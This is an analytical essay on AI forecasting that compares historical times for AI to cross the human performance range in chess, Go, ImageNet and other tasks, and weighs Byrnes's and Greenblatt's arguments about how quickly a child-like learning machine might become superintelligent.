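Nobody in the table got a date by measuring a machine's mental age at several points and extrapolating. Premise 2 of the argument requires such measurements, because it derives the adult date from the rate of development so far. Voss comes closest, with a system that he places at a mental age of three to four and later on its way to five, but he hasn't published the scores. Even if he had, two points so close together wouldn't support a forecast of the next fourteen years.

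Forecasters had little evidence about whether the later stages of AI development would be quick or slow. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a poll of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference, whose median dates were 2030 for AI passing a third-grade exam and 2045 for Nobel-level research. These medians are fifteen years apart, but no machine had reached either level, so respondents had no example from which to work out a rate of progress.

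### Were these forecasts at all?

Goertzel and Voss could object that they were describing what they would do with the money, and that it is unfair to mark a plan as a failed forecast when nobody paid for it. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that he was progressing "much more slowly and erratically" than he could with full funding. Brooks has a different defence, which is that he and Stein presented Cog from the start as a way to understand human cognition. Phil Husbands, a researcher at Sussex, told Jackson, in *Rodney Brooks is trying to build a human*, that even a failure would teach people a lot. (In the same profile, Brooks said "We're building a human being", so readers can be forgiven for expecting one.)

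The objection is fair as far as it goes. An unfunded plan that misses its date tells us almost nothing about whether the design would have worked. It also gives no support to the date, and anyone who wants to know when the machine will exist has to include the chance that the money never comes. Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of getting its funding, a 50% chance of success within five years if it does, and no chance otherwise. The probability of a toddler in five years is then

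$$0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1,$$

or 10%, even though its designer can honestly say "five years, if you pay for it".

A conditional plan can still be tested if its author measures it in work instead of calendar years. Goertzel's plan called for 33 people for five years, or 165 person-years. If his team put that much full-time work into the design without producing a toddler-level AI, he could not blame the budget alone, whatever the year. Turing's figure for the whole adult program was 3,000 person-years.

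### What a testable projection would state

A company could make a projection that outsiders can mark right or wrong. For example, it might say that if it has sixty staff by January 2027, there is a 70% chance that its system will match the average ten-year-old on every part of a named children's test by December 2028. Outside psychologists would give the test, using questions the company has never seen. The system would also have to make coffee in unfamiliar kitchens after a week of practice.

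Requiring the system to pass every part of the test prevents excellent arithmetic from making up for a lack of memory. The practice limit distinguishes a machine that learns like a ten-year-old from one that only scores like one. For the same reason, the company should state how much text, video and practice the system had before that week began. The probability matters because one missed projection at 70% is weak evidence against a forecaster, but missing seven out of ten such projections clearly shows overconfidence.

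The company would also need to publish dates and scores for earlier ages, say four, six and eight, so that people could see whether the system was on schedule and gaining skills in roughly the order a child does. It should say in advance how a delay would change the later dates. For example, if the system reached the six-year-old level on time but the eight-year-old level a year late, would the date for the eighteen-year-old level move back by one year or by five? The date for the adult level needs its own probability and its own reason. If the reason is that the system will keep developing at the same rate, the scores at four, six, eight and ten should already show a steady rate.

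## How far apart child, adult and superhuman ability are

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, suggested a scale of intelligence that, unlike mental age, continues far beyond the average adult. A ten-year-old, an average adult and Albert Einstein would presumably all sit close together near the bottom of that scale.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) begins with the everyday picture of intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own line has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end and extends far to the right. The village idiot and Einstein are almost touching.

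Yudkowsky argues that the village idiot and Einstein have brains of the same design, each with a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that the genetic differences between them are minor. A chimpanzee's brain differs from both by much more. He also thinks there is a long stretch of possible intelligence above Einstein, because evolution shaped human brains for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, so they do science very inefficiently. A person needs full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. A mind designed for such work could presumably do it far better.

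The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed with the picture when he saw it at a conference in 2006, telling Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". A reader commenting on the essay at Overcoming Bias noted that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and thought this supported Yudkowsky because it put even mice close to Einstein. But it could equally mean that shared brain parts are a poor measure of ability, since mice have them and can't do physics.

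How far intelligence can exceed Einstein's is also partly conjecture. Yudkowsky's examples are planet-sized brains from science fiction, and he admits that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage (2015) quotes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, suspected that AI research might one day reach a barrier of growing complexity that also limits humans. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours but are not superintelligent.

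Brundage was reviewing *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom repeats Yudkowsky's comparison. Bostrom says a dumb person and a clever one "have nearly indistinguishable minds" in a remark collected at organism.earth.

### From distance to speed

The claim so far is that the human range is small compared with the range of possible minds. In a 2015 talk quoted in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015), Bostrom also claimed that AI would cross the human range quickly. He said that AI would need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and more again to reach the village idiot's. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", he said, referring to a celebrated physicist.

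Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates the idea with hypothetical dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, had found this very convincing when he first heard it.

Even if the gap in ability between the village idiot and Einstein is small, AI would cross it quickly only if engineers needed little extra work to improve the machine that much. The similarity of human brains doesn't establish that they would. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that collects historical evidence about AI, compares brains with runners' bodies, which have nearly identical designs even though the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

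AI Impacts also explains why people would differ in ability no matter how hard brains were to improve. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people always carry different sets of them. The resulting differences in ability don't show how hard it is to improve a brain, just as breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse but doesn't show how hard it is to make the machine better. Similarly, a brain-dead person has much the same brain architecture as a living one, but this doesn't show that the step between them is easy.

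Physical differences between brains can be modest while differences in output are large. *How wide is human level intelligence*, by a writer called tickybob, gives the standard deviation of neuron counts in the human cortex as 10 to 17% of the average. A person two standard deviations above the average would then have between

$$\frac{1.20}{0.80} = 1.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1.34}{0.66} \approx 2.0$$

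times as many neurons as a person two below it. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. Neuron counts explain only part of such differences, if that. The comparison does show that a small gap on one scale can be a big gap on another, and neither scale is marked in years of engineering.

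### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he added that the distance had taken up less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

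Seven percent of 75 years is five and a quarter years, which is a short time in the history of a science but much longer than "a few moments". A former employee of MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, remembered the earlier claim as days, weeks or months. The concession puzzled other readers, who had always thought the chart was about how much smarter than Einstein something could be. Yudkowsky replied that his mistake was about how long AI would take to get from one level to the other, and that he hadn't been talking about the range above Einstein.

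One explanation people in the discussion gave for the slow crossing of the human range was that knowledge can substitute for intelligence. A language model has read so much, including so many worked solutions, that it can compete with people while still being a poor learner. If adding knowledge raises performance more slowly than adding intelligence would, a model that improves mainly by learning more facts and methods will take longer to pass through the human range. On this view, the village idiot and Einstein could still be close in intelligence, but language models move from one's level of performance to the other's mainly by gaining knowledge.

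Another explanation was that models learn by imitating people. Anyone with a large budget can collect ordinary people's writing from the internet, so a model that learns to imitate it reaches a roughly human level quickly. Text that shows how the cleverest people think is much scarcer, so further progress is slower. A machine that did not start by imitating people might not slow down at that level.

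Someone replied that there was no slowdown to explain. For example, the length of tasks that models can complete had kept growing at least as fast after developers stopped relying mainly on more training text. The defender of the imitation theory answered that this was the wrong comparison, because a single training run takes a model from random numbers to roughly human ability in months, while each step beyond that has needed new research by humans. Both observations can be true, since the first is about progress from one model to the next and the second is about progress within a training run.

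Events since then support the reply about measured progress. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 can't have been pure imitation, because there was no proof to imitate. If Yudkowsky was right that AI reached the village idiot's level in 2024, then in mathematics, at least, it went from that level to helping solve a famous open problem in about two years. He may have conceded a little early, though a claim that this would take days or weeks would still be wrong.

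### Draughts, chess and Go

AI Impacts has tested the speed claim on particular tasks by finding the year when AI first performed like a weak human and the year when it matched or beat the best humans. Most of its dates are estimates, and some are unreliable.

The first draughts program ran in 1951, and by about 1956 Arthur Samuel's program could probably beat beginners. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* treats this match as the point when programs reached the top of the human range, about 38 years after Samuel's program, although Tinsley may still have been the better player.

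AI took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to go from beginner to superhuman level at chess, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Ability is measured in Elo ratings, where a player 400 points ahead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. The first complete chess program had a beginner's rating of around 800, though that figure comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. In 2006 the program Rybka was rated 2902, and Kasparov, the top human, was rated 2851.

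Programs kept improving, and the best had reached 3558 by July 2020. Their average yearly gains before and after passing the best human were

$$\frac{2902 - 800}{49} \approx 43 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3558 - 2902}{14} \approx 47 \text{ points.}$$

Bostrom told his audience that AI progress wouldn't stop at human level, which he called "Humanville Station", but would probably "swoosh right by". Chess programs did keep improving past human level, but at roughly the same rate as before.

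The ratings also allow a rough check on the claim about size. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, so the human range from beginner to champion covers about 2,080 points. By 2020 machines had added about 680 points above Carlsen, a third as much. Programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other, so human and machine ratings aren't fully comparable. Draughts may have even less room above the best humans. Researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a champion who almost never loses is already close to perfect. Physics and military planning might have far more room above the best human, but they have no Elo ratings with which to measure it.

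The first Go program dates from 1968. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beating the top player, though it gives no firm date for when programs reached beginner level.

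### StarCraft, eyes and photographs

The video game StarCraft came out in 1998, and programmers could probably have written a bot that beat novices right away. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional, 5–0. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, says AI took about 21 years to go from beating novices to beating a strong professional, although the dates are only 20 years apart and AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II.

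AlphaStar had not passed the best players by October 2019, when Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) reported that it could beat 99.8% of human players. Many observers thought it won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right. A limit on how fast it could issue commands would change the date it reached "human level", even if its strategy stayed the same.

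In medical diagnosis, by contrast, AI started near the top of the human range. In 1996 a program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, correctly flagged 88.4% of the patients who had it and cleared 83.5% of those who didn't. Individual eye doctors average about 82% and 95%. Google's system reached 97.5% and 93.4% in 2016, performing about as well as the eight doctors it was compared with. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says this took about ten years, but the dates given are twenty years apart.

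The quickest crossing of the human range in the collection is in ImageNet, a contest in which a program gets five guesses at the main object in a photograph. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five untrained people, who were right on 74 to 89% of the pictures, with a median of 81%. A neural network called AlexNet passed that median in 2012. In 2015 another network reached an error rate of 4.5%, just below the 5.1% of the best trained person on record, who had practised on only a few hundred pictures.

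Image recognition models beat people in the contest, but humans still outperformed them in real-world uses, according to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024). It reported this gap even though the models did well on datasets made to be difficult.

### Writing and mathematics since 2020

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could write a passable short news article but tended to contradict itself in longer pieces. Five years later, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on a test by Hendrycks and colleagues that compares models with a well-educated adult. There is no agreed way to judge when a model writes better than the best novelist.

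In mathematics the change was larger. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers reliably but got most four-digit sums wrong. In 2025 two systems built on language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2026 AI resolved the Riemann hypothesis, with some human guidance. In about six years, AI went from being worse at arithmetic than a ten-year-old to solving a problem that no human mathematician had been able to solve.

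| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | About level with the champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Above beginner, by 1987 | Best human, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20, without reaching the top |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert, 1996 | Level with experts, 2016 | About 20, for the top of the range only |
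| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |
| Writing | Passable short articles, 2020 | Well-educated adult, 2025 | About 5, without reaching the top |
| Mathematics | Below a ten-year-old's arithmetic, 2020 | Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | About 6 |

Each of these crossings took more than a year. The fastest was in the quiz show Jeopardy!, where AI went from the level of a weaker champion to beating the record-holder Ken Jennings in two or three years. AI Impacts guessed that AI would have needed at least a decade to cross the whole range, starting from beginner level.

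### Why some crossings took decades

Draughts and chess programs entered the human range in the 1950s, when computers were extremely slow, and their programmers then had to wait for faster hardware and develop better methods. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of the program Stockfish on different amounts of computing time, and attributes 30 to 50% of the progress in chess ratings to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. Progress through the upper part of the human range was still slow. In 1984 the leading program on a Swedish list of home chess computers had a rating of 1631, a little above the average human player's. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that programs on such machines passed top human level in 2005, 21 years later.

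Progress on ImageNet looks fast partly because it is measured from a late starting point. Researchers had worked on image recognition for at least 14 years before a program matched an untrained person. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team in the 2010 and 2011 contests got at least 25% of the pictures wrong. AlexNet then got about 16% wrong. This powerful new method brought AI into the human range, and its successors continued through that range. Language models had a similar advantage in writing and mathematics, and they used far more computing power.

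How long a program takes to cross the human range also depends on how wide that range is. Everybody practises recognizing objects from infancy, so an ordinary adult has little left to gain. A chess champion has years of study that a beginner lacks, and a program has to cover the whole difference. If the contest organizers had trained people for ten years to tell apart hundreds of dog breeds and mushrooms, the best human score would probably have been higher and programs would have taken longer to cross the range.

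### A machine at the level of a ten-year-old

Ten-year-olds are already within the adult range at many tasks, since some adults read or calculate less well than some children. An AI at that level would therefore have only part of the range left to cross. The hypothetical developmental AI described earlier matches a ten-year-old in 2035. It would reach the level of the best humans between 2038 and 2041 if that took three to six years, as in the recent fast cases, or in 2084 if it took as long as it did for chess programs. The claim that superintelligence must still be far off at that point assumes that progress will be as slow as it was in chess, and that assumption needs to be justified.

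The spans in the table average about 21 years, but this average doesn't settle the matter. Some spans cover the whole human range and others only part of it, half the rows are games, and the average depends on which tasks AI Impacts happened to study.

AI might cross the human range in general ability faster than the games suggest. AI Impacts points out that training may affect general intelligence less than it affects a narrow skill, which would make the human range narrower. But to beat the best humans at nearly everything, a machine has to cross the range in nearly every skill, including the slow ones. Suppose it needs ten skills and starts on them all together, and nine take three years each while the tenth takes thirty. The average is 5.7 years, but the machine needs thirty years to have all ten. AI Impacts thought robots were still near the clumsy end of the human range at handling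 physical objects, and that nobody expected them to reach normal human ability soon. How much one slow skill holds back the rest depends on how the skills are connected. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that human abilities sometimes support each other, sometimes are largely unrelated and sometimes interfere with each other.

The times in the table also measure the progress of whole research fields. Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range because progress came from people writing new programs, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* leaves such training runs out of its crossing times because the first weak programs were decades older. But it says they may be a better guide to how fast a transformative AI would pass through the human range. A developmental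 AI would be a single system that learns, so its crossing time could depend much more on how fast it learns than on how long researchers took to build it.

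## The argument that a machine able to learn like a child would soon be superintelligent

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who guessed that a human-like learner was 5 to 25 years away, thinks a machine that learned as people do would cross the human range quickly, as AlphaZero did, rather than over decades, as the field of computer chess did. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that it would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden jump in a machine's intelligence.) If he is right, superintelligence could arrive soon after an AI equivalent to a ten-year-old, even if it is far more capable.

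His case has four steps:

1. Human intelligence comes from a fairly simple way of learning, which language models lack.
2. A machine that learned this way would have to build up its own understanding of the world, so researchers would do most of their work before it looked useful.
3. Once it did look useful, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research would make it superintelligent.
4. Training would take weeks, so this research would fit into zero to two years.

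### One brain design for every job

Byrnes's evidence for a simple core is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He thinks its roughly 100 million similar units all use more or less the same learning method, which starts out random and acquires its knowledge from experience. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the small human genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people used this one learning method to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah.

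A person can get better at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot over a few hours of practice, without engineers redesigning their brain. Byrnes expects the same of a machine that learns the way the brain does. He thinks it will learn each new job itself, so nobody will have to adapt it. By contrast, many economists assume that people will have to do this adapting, and many AI researchers assume that AIs will eventually do it.

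So he cares much less about what a machine knows than about what it can work out. His superintelligence might never have heard of cryptocurrency. If someone asked about it, the machine would spend a day reading and trying out the code, which at its speed would amount to months or years of study. It would then understand the subject better than any human expert.

One objection is that somebody should have found such a powerful method by now. Byrnes answers that good ideas sometimes arrive late, as wheels on suitcases did. In June 2025 he also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof arrived seventeen months later, which confirms that a solution can exist for a very long time before anyone finds it. But a language model did much of the work of finding it, which is awkward for Byrnes.

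### Why it would look useless for so long

Byrnes thinks that imitating human writing, which gets language models to a roughly human level quickly, also naturally limits them to what people already know. People learn from each other differently. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob has said, she asks him what he means, whereas a language model trained on Bob's words becomes more likely to produce those words in a similar context. Children can even develop a language without having one to copy, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained on no grammatical text would ever invent a grammar.

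A machine that learned like these children would have no shortcut to human level. It would have to understand language and stick to a long piece of work before it could do much that a language model can't already do. Byrnes argues that anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from reaching that point. Until then it would look like a toy. He compares it with probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that has a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters but that almost everyone else ignores.

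He guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research ("I dunno, maybe") to get from the machine first doing something clearly impressive to superintelligence. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that the *AI 2027* scenario gives for the same gap. Fifteen researchers could do thirty person-years of work in two years. At the lower end of his range, a single training run would take the machine through the impressive stage to superintelligence, perhaps in the same week.

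The two views also explain a fast takeoff differently. Byrnes uses a formula of Nick Bostrom's, which in plain words is

$$\text{speed of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort put into improving the AI}}{\text{difficulty of improving it}}.$$

In *AI 2027*, AI progress is hard and getting harder, but effort rises faster than the difficulty because AIs speed up AI research. Byrnes expects progress to be easy once somebody has the right method, so a small group could advance quickly without help from AI.

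A machine that learned as well as a ten-year-old could get better at a job from week to week, which language models generally can't do. By Byrnes's standard, that would probably be impressive enough to start the countdown to superintelligence. Superintelligence would then be at most two years away, and possibly much less, since some of the thirty person-years of work might already be done.

The final step is about training time. Byrnes guesses that a machine could go from "birth" to adult level in a couple of weeks. He assumes that it would learn at least 100 times faster than a person, by running faster, having many experiences at once and wasting less time. But at exactly 100 times human speed, eighteen years of growing up would take 66 days. To finish in two weeks, the machine would need a speed-up of

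$$\frac{18 \times 365}{14} \approx 470.$$

If it managed that and developed at an even pace, it would reach the ten-year-old level on the eighth day and the adult level about six days later. (Whether anyone can compress experience that much is a separate problem.)

Byrnes also thinks the machine would need very little hardware. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could do all the training, though it might take many months, and that in practice researchers would use about ten data-centre chips. The total would be about a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4. These estimates depend on his view of what the brain computes, and nobody has built a machine that could confirm it.

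### AlphaZero and ordinary life

AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights, and it used no human games. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using the network's predictions to decide which ones to explore. After the game, it adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search had favored and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search better, which produced better games to learn from.

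AlphaZero didn't learn by copying people, so there was no particular reason for its skill to stop at their level. Byrnes expects the same of a brain-like machine. He thinks getting it to human understanding would be laborious, and getting it further would mostly take more training. In the discussion below a later post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), he points out that AlphaZero's 72-hour training runs took it well past what chess and Go players had worked out over centuries.

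Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has tried to quantify the effect of more training using AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from 2400, about the level of the thousandth-best human, to 4000, somewhat above the best. Greenblatt warns that comparing two points in a single run can overstate the speed of progress. He estimates that near the human level, ten times as much computation improved play by 2 to 4 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical difference in skill between human players.

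In his example, a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above it. By his estimate, covering those 5.5 standard deviations takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. But he expects AIs in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase by the time they match top humans. If that rate held for the whole distance, the increase would be

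$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000 \text{ times}.$$

A research group that had been training on ten chips could probably find 300 or even 3,000, but it would have a much harder time finding 380,000.

Go is also unusually easy to practise. Its rules are exact, so a program can simulate millions of games against itself. It always has an opponent of the right strength, and each game ends with a clear winner. A machine learning to run a restaurant can't simulate next year's customers exactly or compete against an equally good copy of the restaurant. If the business fails after three years, the owners may still disagree about whether the food or the location was to blame.

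One reader of Byrnes's post made this kind of objection and concluded that takeoff would initially be much slower than Go suggests. In defense of the analogy, children don't have exact rules or an automatic score either, and they still become competent adults, which is a good reason to think a machine could too. But children grow up among adults who already know how to run restaurants and do physics. Once a machine had learned everything those adults could teach, it would have to run its own experiments, as human scientists do, and some of these would be slow however fast it could think.

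### A fixed ten-year-old and a growing one

Byrnes lists several ways to improve on a human brain, including more neurons, higher speed, copying, merging what the copies have learned, and better motivation. He would like the machine to be more interested in ideas than in status and gossip. The value of these advantages depends on whether the machine is still developing.

Take a developmental AI that lives through childhood at 50 times human speed. If nothing else limits it, it reaches the ten-year-old level after

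$$\frac{10 \times 365}{50} = 73 \text{ days}.$$

Another eight years of development take 58 days, so the machine is an adult about four months after it started.

Now suppose its development stops at ten, however much it practices. Its owners make ten thousand fast copies, which together do as much work in a day as 500,000 children. The copies could be very useful for sorting a country's old photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes. But if the owners ask for a new theory of gravity, they will get half a million answers at a ten-year-old's level. One of them might contain a lucky idea, though none of the copies could recognize it.

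In an intermediate case, a machine might keep a ten-year-old's learning ability permanently while adding to its knowledge. Human children can't show us this case because they grow up. After a year at 50 times human speed, the machine would have fifty years of experience. It could know a great deal of law by then and still be stuck on any problem that a ten-year-old can't learn to solve.

A machine that does keep growing would reach adult ability sooner because of its speed, but speed may not raise its final level. If it levelled off at the end of its teens, as people do, it would have the ability of an adult but could do fifty years of study in one year. It might then overtake human experts in many subjects. But to reach the kind of superintelligence Byrnes describes, it would probably also need a larger network or some way to combine what its copies learn.

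### Copies that share what they learn

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who defines AGI by learning on the job, thinks that combining the copies' experience might be enough for superintelligence. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes how hard it is to teach a language model anything lasting. He compares it to a way of teaching the saxophone that would never work, in which the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions alone.

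If developers solved this problem, a company could put copies of one AI into different jobs and combine everything they learned. Patel thinks such an AI might quite quickly become, in effect, a superintelligence, even if nobody improved its algorithms. Suppose 10,000 copies each do a different job for a year at human speed. Together they gain 10,000 years of experience, or 250 forty-year careers. If the pooling works perfectly, every copy then knows what all the others learned. A surgeon who was also a good chemist, tax lawyer and machinist would notice connections that a specialist in only one of those fields would miss.

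Engineers already do something similar during training, when many chips process different examples and combine the resulting changes to the network at each step. Copies that had worked separately for a month would be harder to combine, because each network would have changed in its own way. Pooling doesn't help copies that can't learn, because they know only what they knew on the first day.

Companies have a strong incentive to release new methods early, so Patel expects the public to see a "broken early version" of this ability well before an AI that learns like a person. In the same essay, he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032.

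Greenblatt, commenting on Patel's essay, added that the copies would improve rapidly only if learning didn't take too much computation. He estimated that a human brain does perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and expected that training runs would soon use $10^{27}$, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. If a machine could learn as much as the best humans do from the same experience and the same amount of computation, developers could therefore make it vastly superhuman almost immediately. Greenblatt took this as a reason to expect that the first good learners would need much more computation than a brain does.

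### Big computers first

Greenblatt's main reply to *Foom & Doom 1* is based on that expectation. He thinks the first working version of a new method will be very inefficient. It might need 1,000 times a human lifetime's computation to match top experts, though it would beat them at some tasks before then. By his figure for a lifetime, this would be about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which a large AI company could afford and a few people in a basement could not. He expects somebody with a much bigger computer to build a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

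He also doubts that a simple idea leads to quick results. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, he says, but researchers still took many years to get to today's models. And he expects developers to combine the new method with imitation of human text, so that it becomes useful earlier and improves more gradually.

Byrnes replied that imitation would get in the way, just as Alice would understand less if a device in her brain made her repeat whatever Bob said. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from other people's examples, and that the question is whether engineers can make any use of human text. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger, because the mixture only has to be useful for a while and companies would have good reason to try it. But the mixture could also shorten the last stage, because adding a child's way of learning to a language model would produce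 a learner that had already been trained on most of what people have written.

They also disagreed about what to conclude from Go programs. Byrnes compared language models to the older programs, which played fairly well, and the future method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that on this analogy, language models would first take over a good deal of human work. The new method would then beat the best humans over a year or two, using an enormous amount of computing, which is not much like a small team taking the world by surprise.

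If Greenblatt's objection is right, takeoff would be slower and easier to see coming, and it would require companies with large data centres. But it would still be fast, because the objection does not imply that several decades would pass between a child-like learner and superintelligence.

### Weaker versions first

Byrnes associates another objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that takeoff will be gradual. Developers can speed machines up, copy them and make them larger even before the machines reach human level. A machine that needs ten times as much experience as a person to learn a task could still be worth paying for if it runs at 50 times human speed. Companies would therefore use weaker machines, making up for their faults with quantity, and the economy would change before superintelligence arrived. In one version of this prediction, the world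 economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year.

Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle slowed it. Researchers would have to be able to build a machine that is clearly on its way to AGI, but then fail to make it superintelligent despite hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of an obstacle that would cause this. If researchers did get stuck, he adds, they could look for the missing tricks in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

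One reader objected that the brain's method may consist of twenty separate innovations, because evolution works by small steps that must each be useful on their own. Researchers might find a few of them, build an AI that was only as capable as an unskilled worker or was very expensive to run, and then need years to find the rest. Another reader replied that people who copy a finished design don't have to follow the order in which it developed. For example, someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

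Byrnes himself replied that a machine with only some of the innovations wouldn't yet be impressive. This defends his estimate partly by measuring from a later starting point. If an AI looks unimpressive for ten years and then becomes superintelligent within one, he can count only the last year.

The dispute over a ten-year-old-equivalent machine is about why it performs like a ten-year-old. A real ten-year-old's brain already has essentially the same design as an adult's and needs more time and experience. If the machine is at that level because it is halfway through its training, its developers may only have to wait. But waiting won't help if the cause is that half of the twenty innovations are missing, and nobody can tell from the machine's test scores how long the research will take.

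### What language models suggest about slow improvement

The history of language models gives some evidence on whether a new method needs a long series of improvements. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the learning method itself has improved much less than this suggests. He gives great weight to the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, but thinks other improvements to the learning method have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* citing this analysis.

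He draws heavily on experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier estimate had put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from models to measure each one's effect, and at small scales they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Some innovations, including the transformer, help more as models get larger. A company that adopts such an innovation once and then builds bigger models will seem to be improving its algorithms every year.

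Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about \$43,000 to train and nanochat costs \$73, so the price fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. His rough breakdown is

$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600,$$

for cheaper hardware, better learning methods, better-tuned software and better training text, in that order. He expects a brain-like machine to depend very little on carefully chosen text, and to train so cheaply that researchers could test new ideas much faster.

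Small gains could mean that the transformer was close to its best from the start, as Byrnes thinks, which would suggest that a new method also gets near its limit quickly. But they could also mean that improvements are hard to find. Excluding the hardware and the text, his breakdown leaves a gain of 12.5 times in seven years. If a brain-like machine began 1,000 times less efficient than the brain and improved at that rate, it would take about 19 years to catch up. Byrnes doesn't consider the comparison with language models strong evidence either way.

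### The successes of 2026

Byrnes's argument begins with the claim that language models lack the core of human intelligence. He has predicted that they will never become superintelligent, however much anyone trains them or adds to them. In June 2025 he expected the world to find out "quite soon" whether he was right.

Much of the evidence since then has gone against him. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI ability it examined, driven by models that reason at length before answering. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that in September, 10,000 AI agents working for OpenAI found a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, resolving one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

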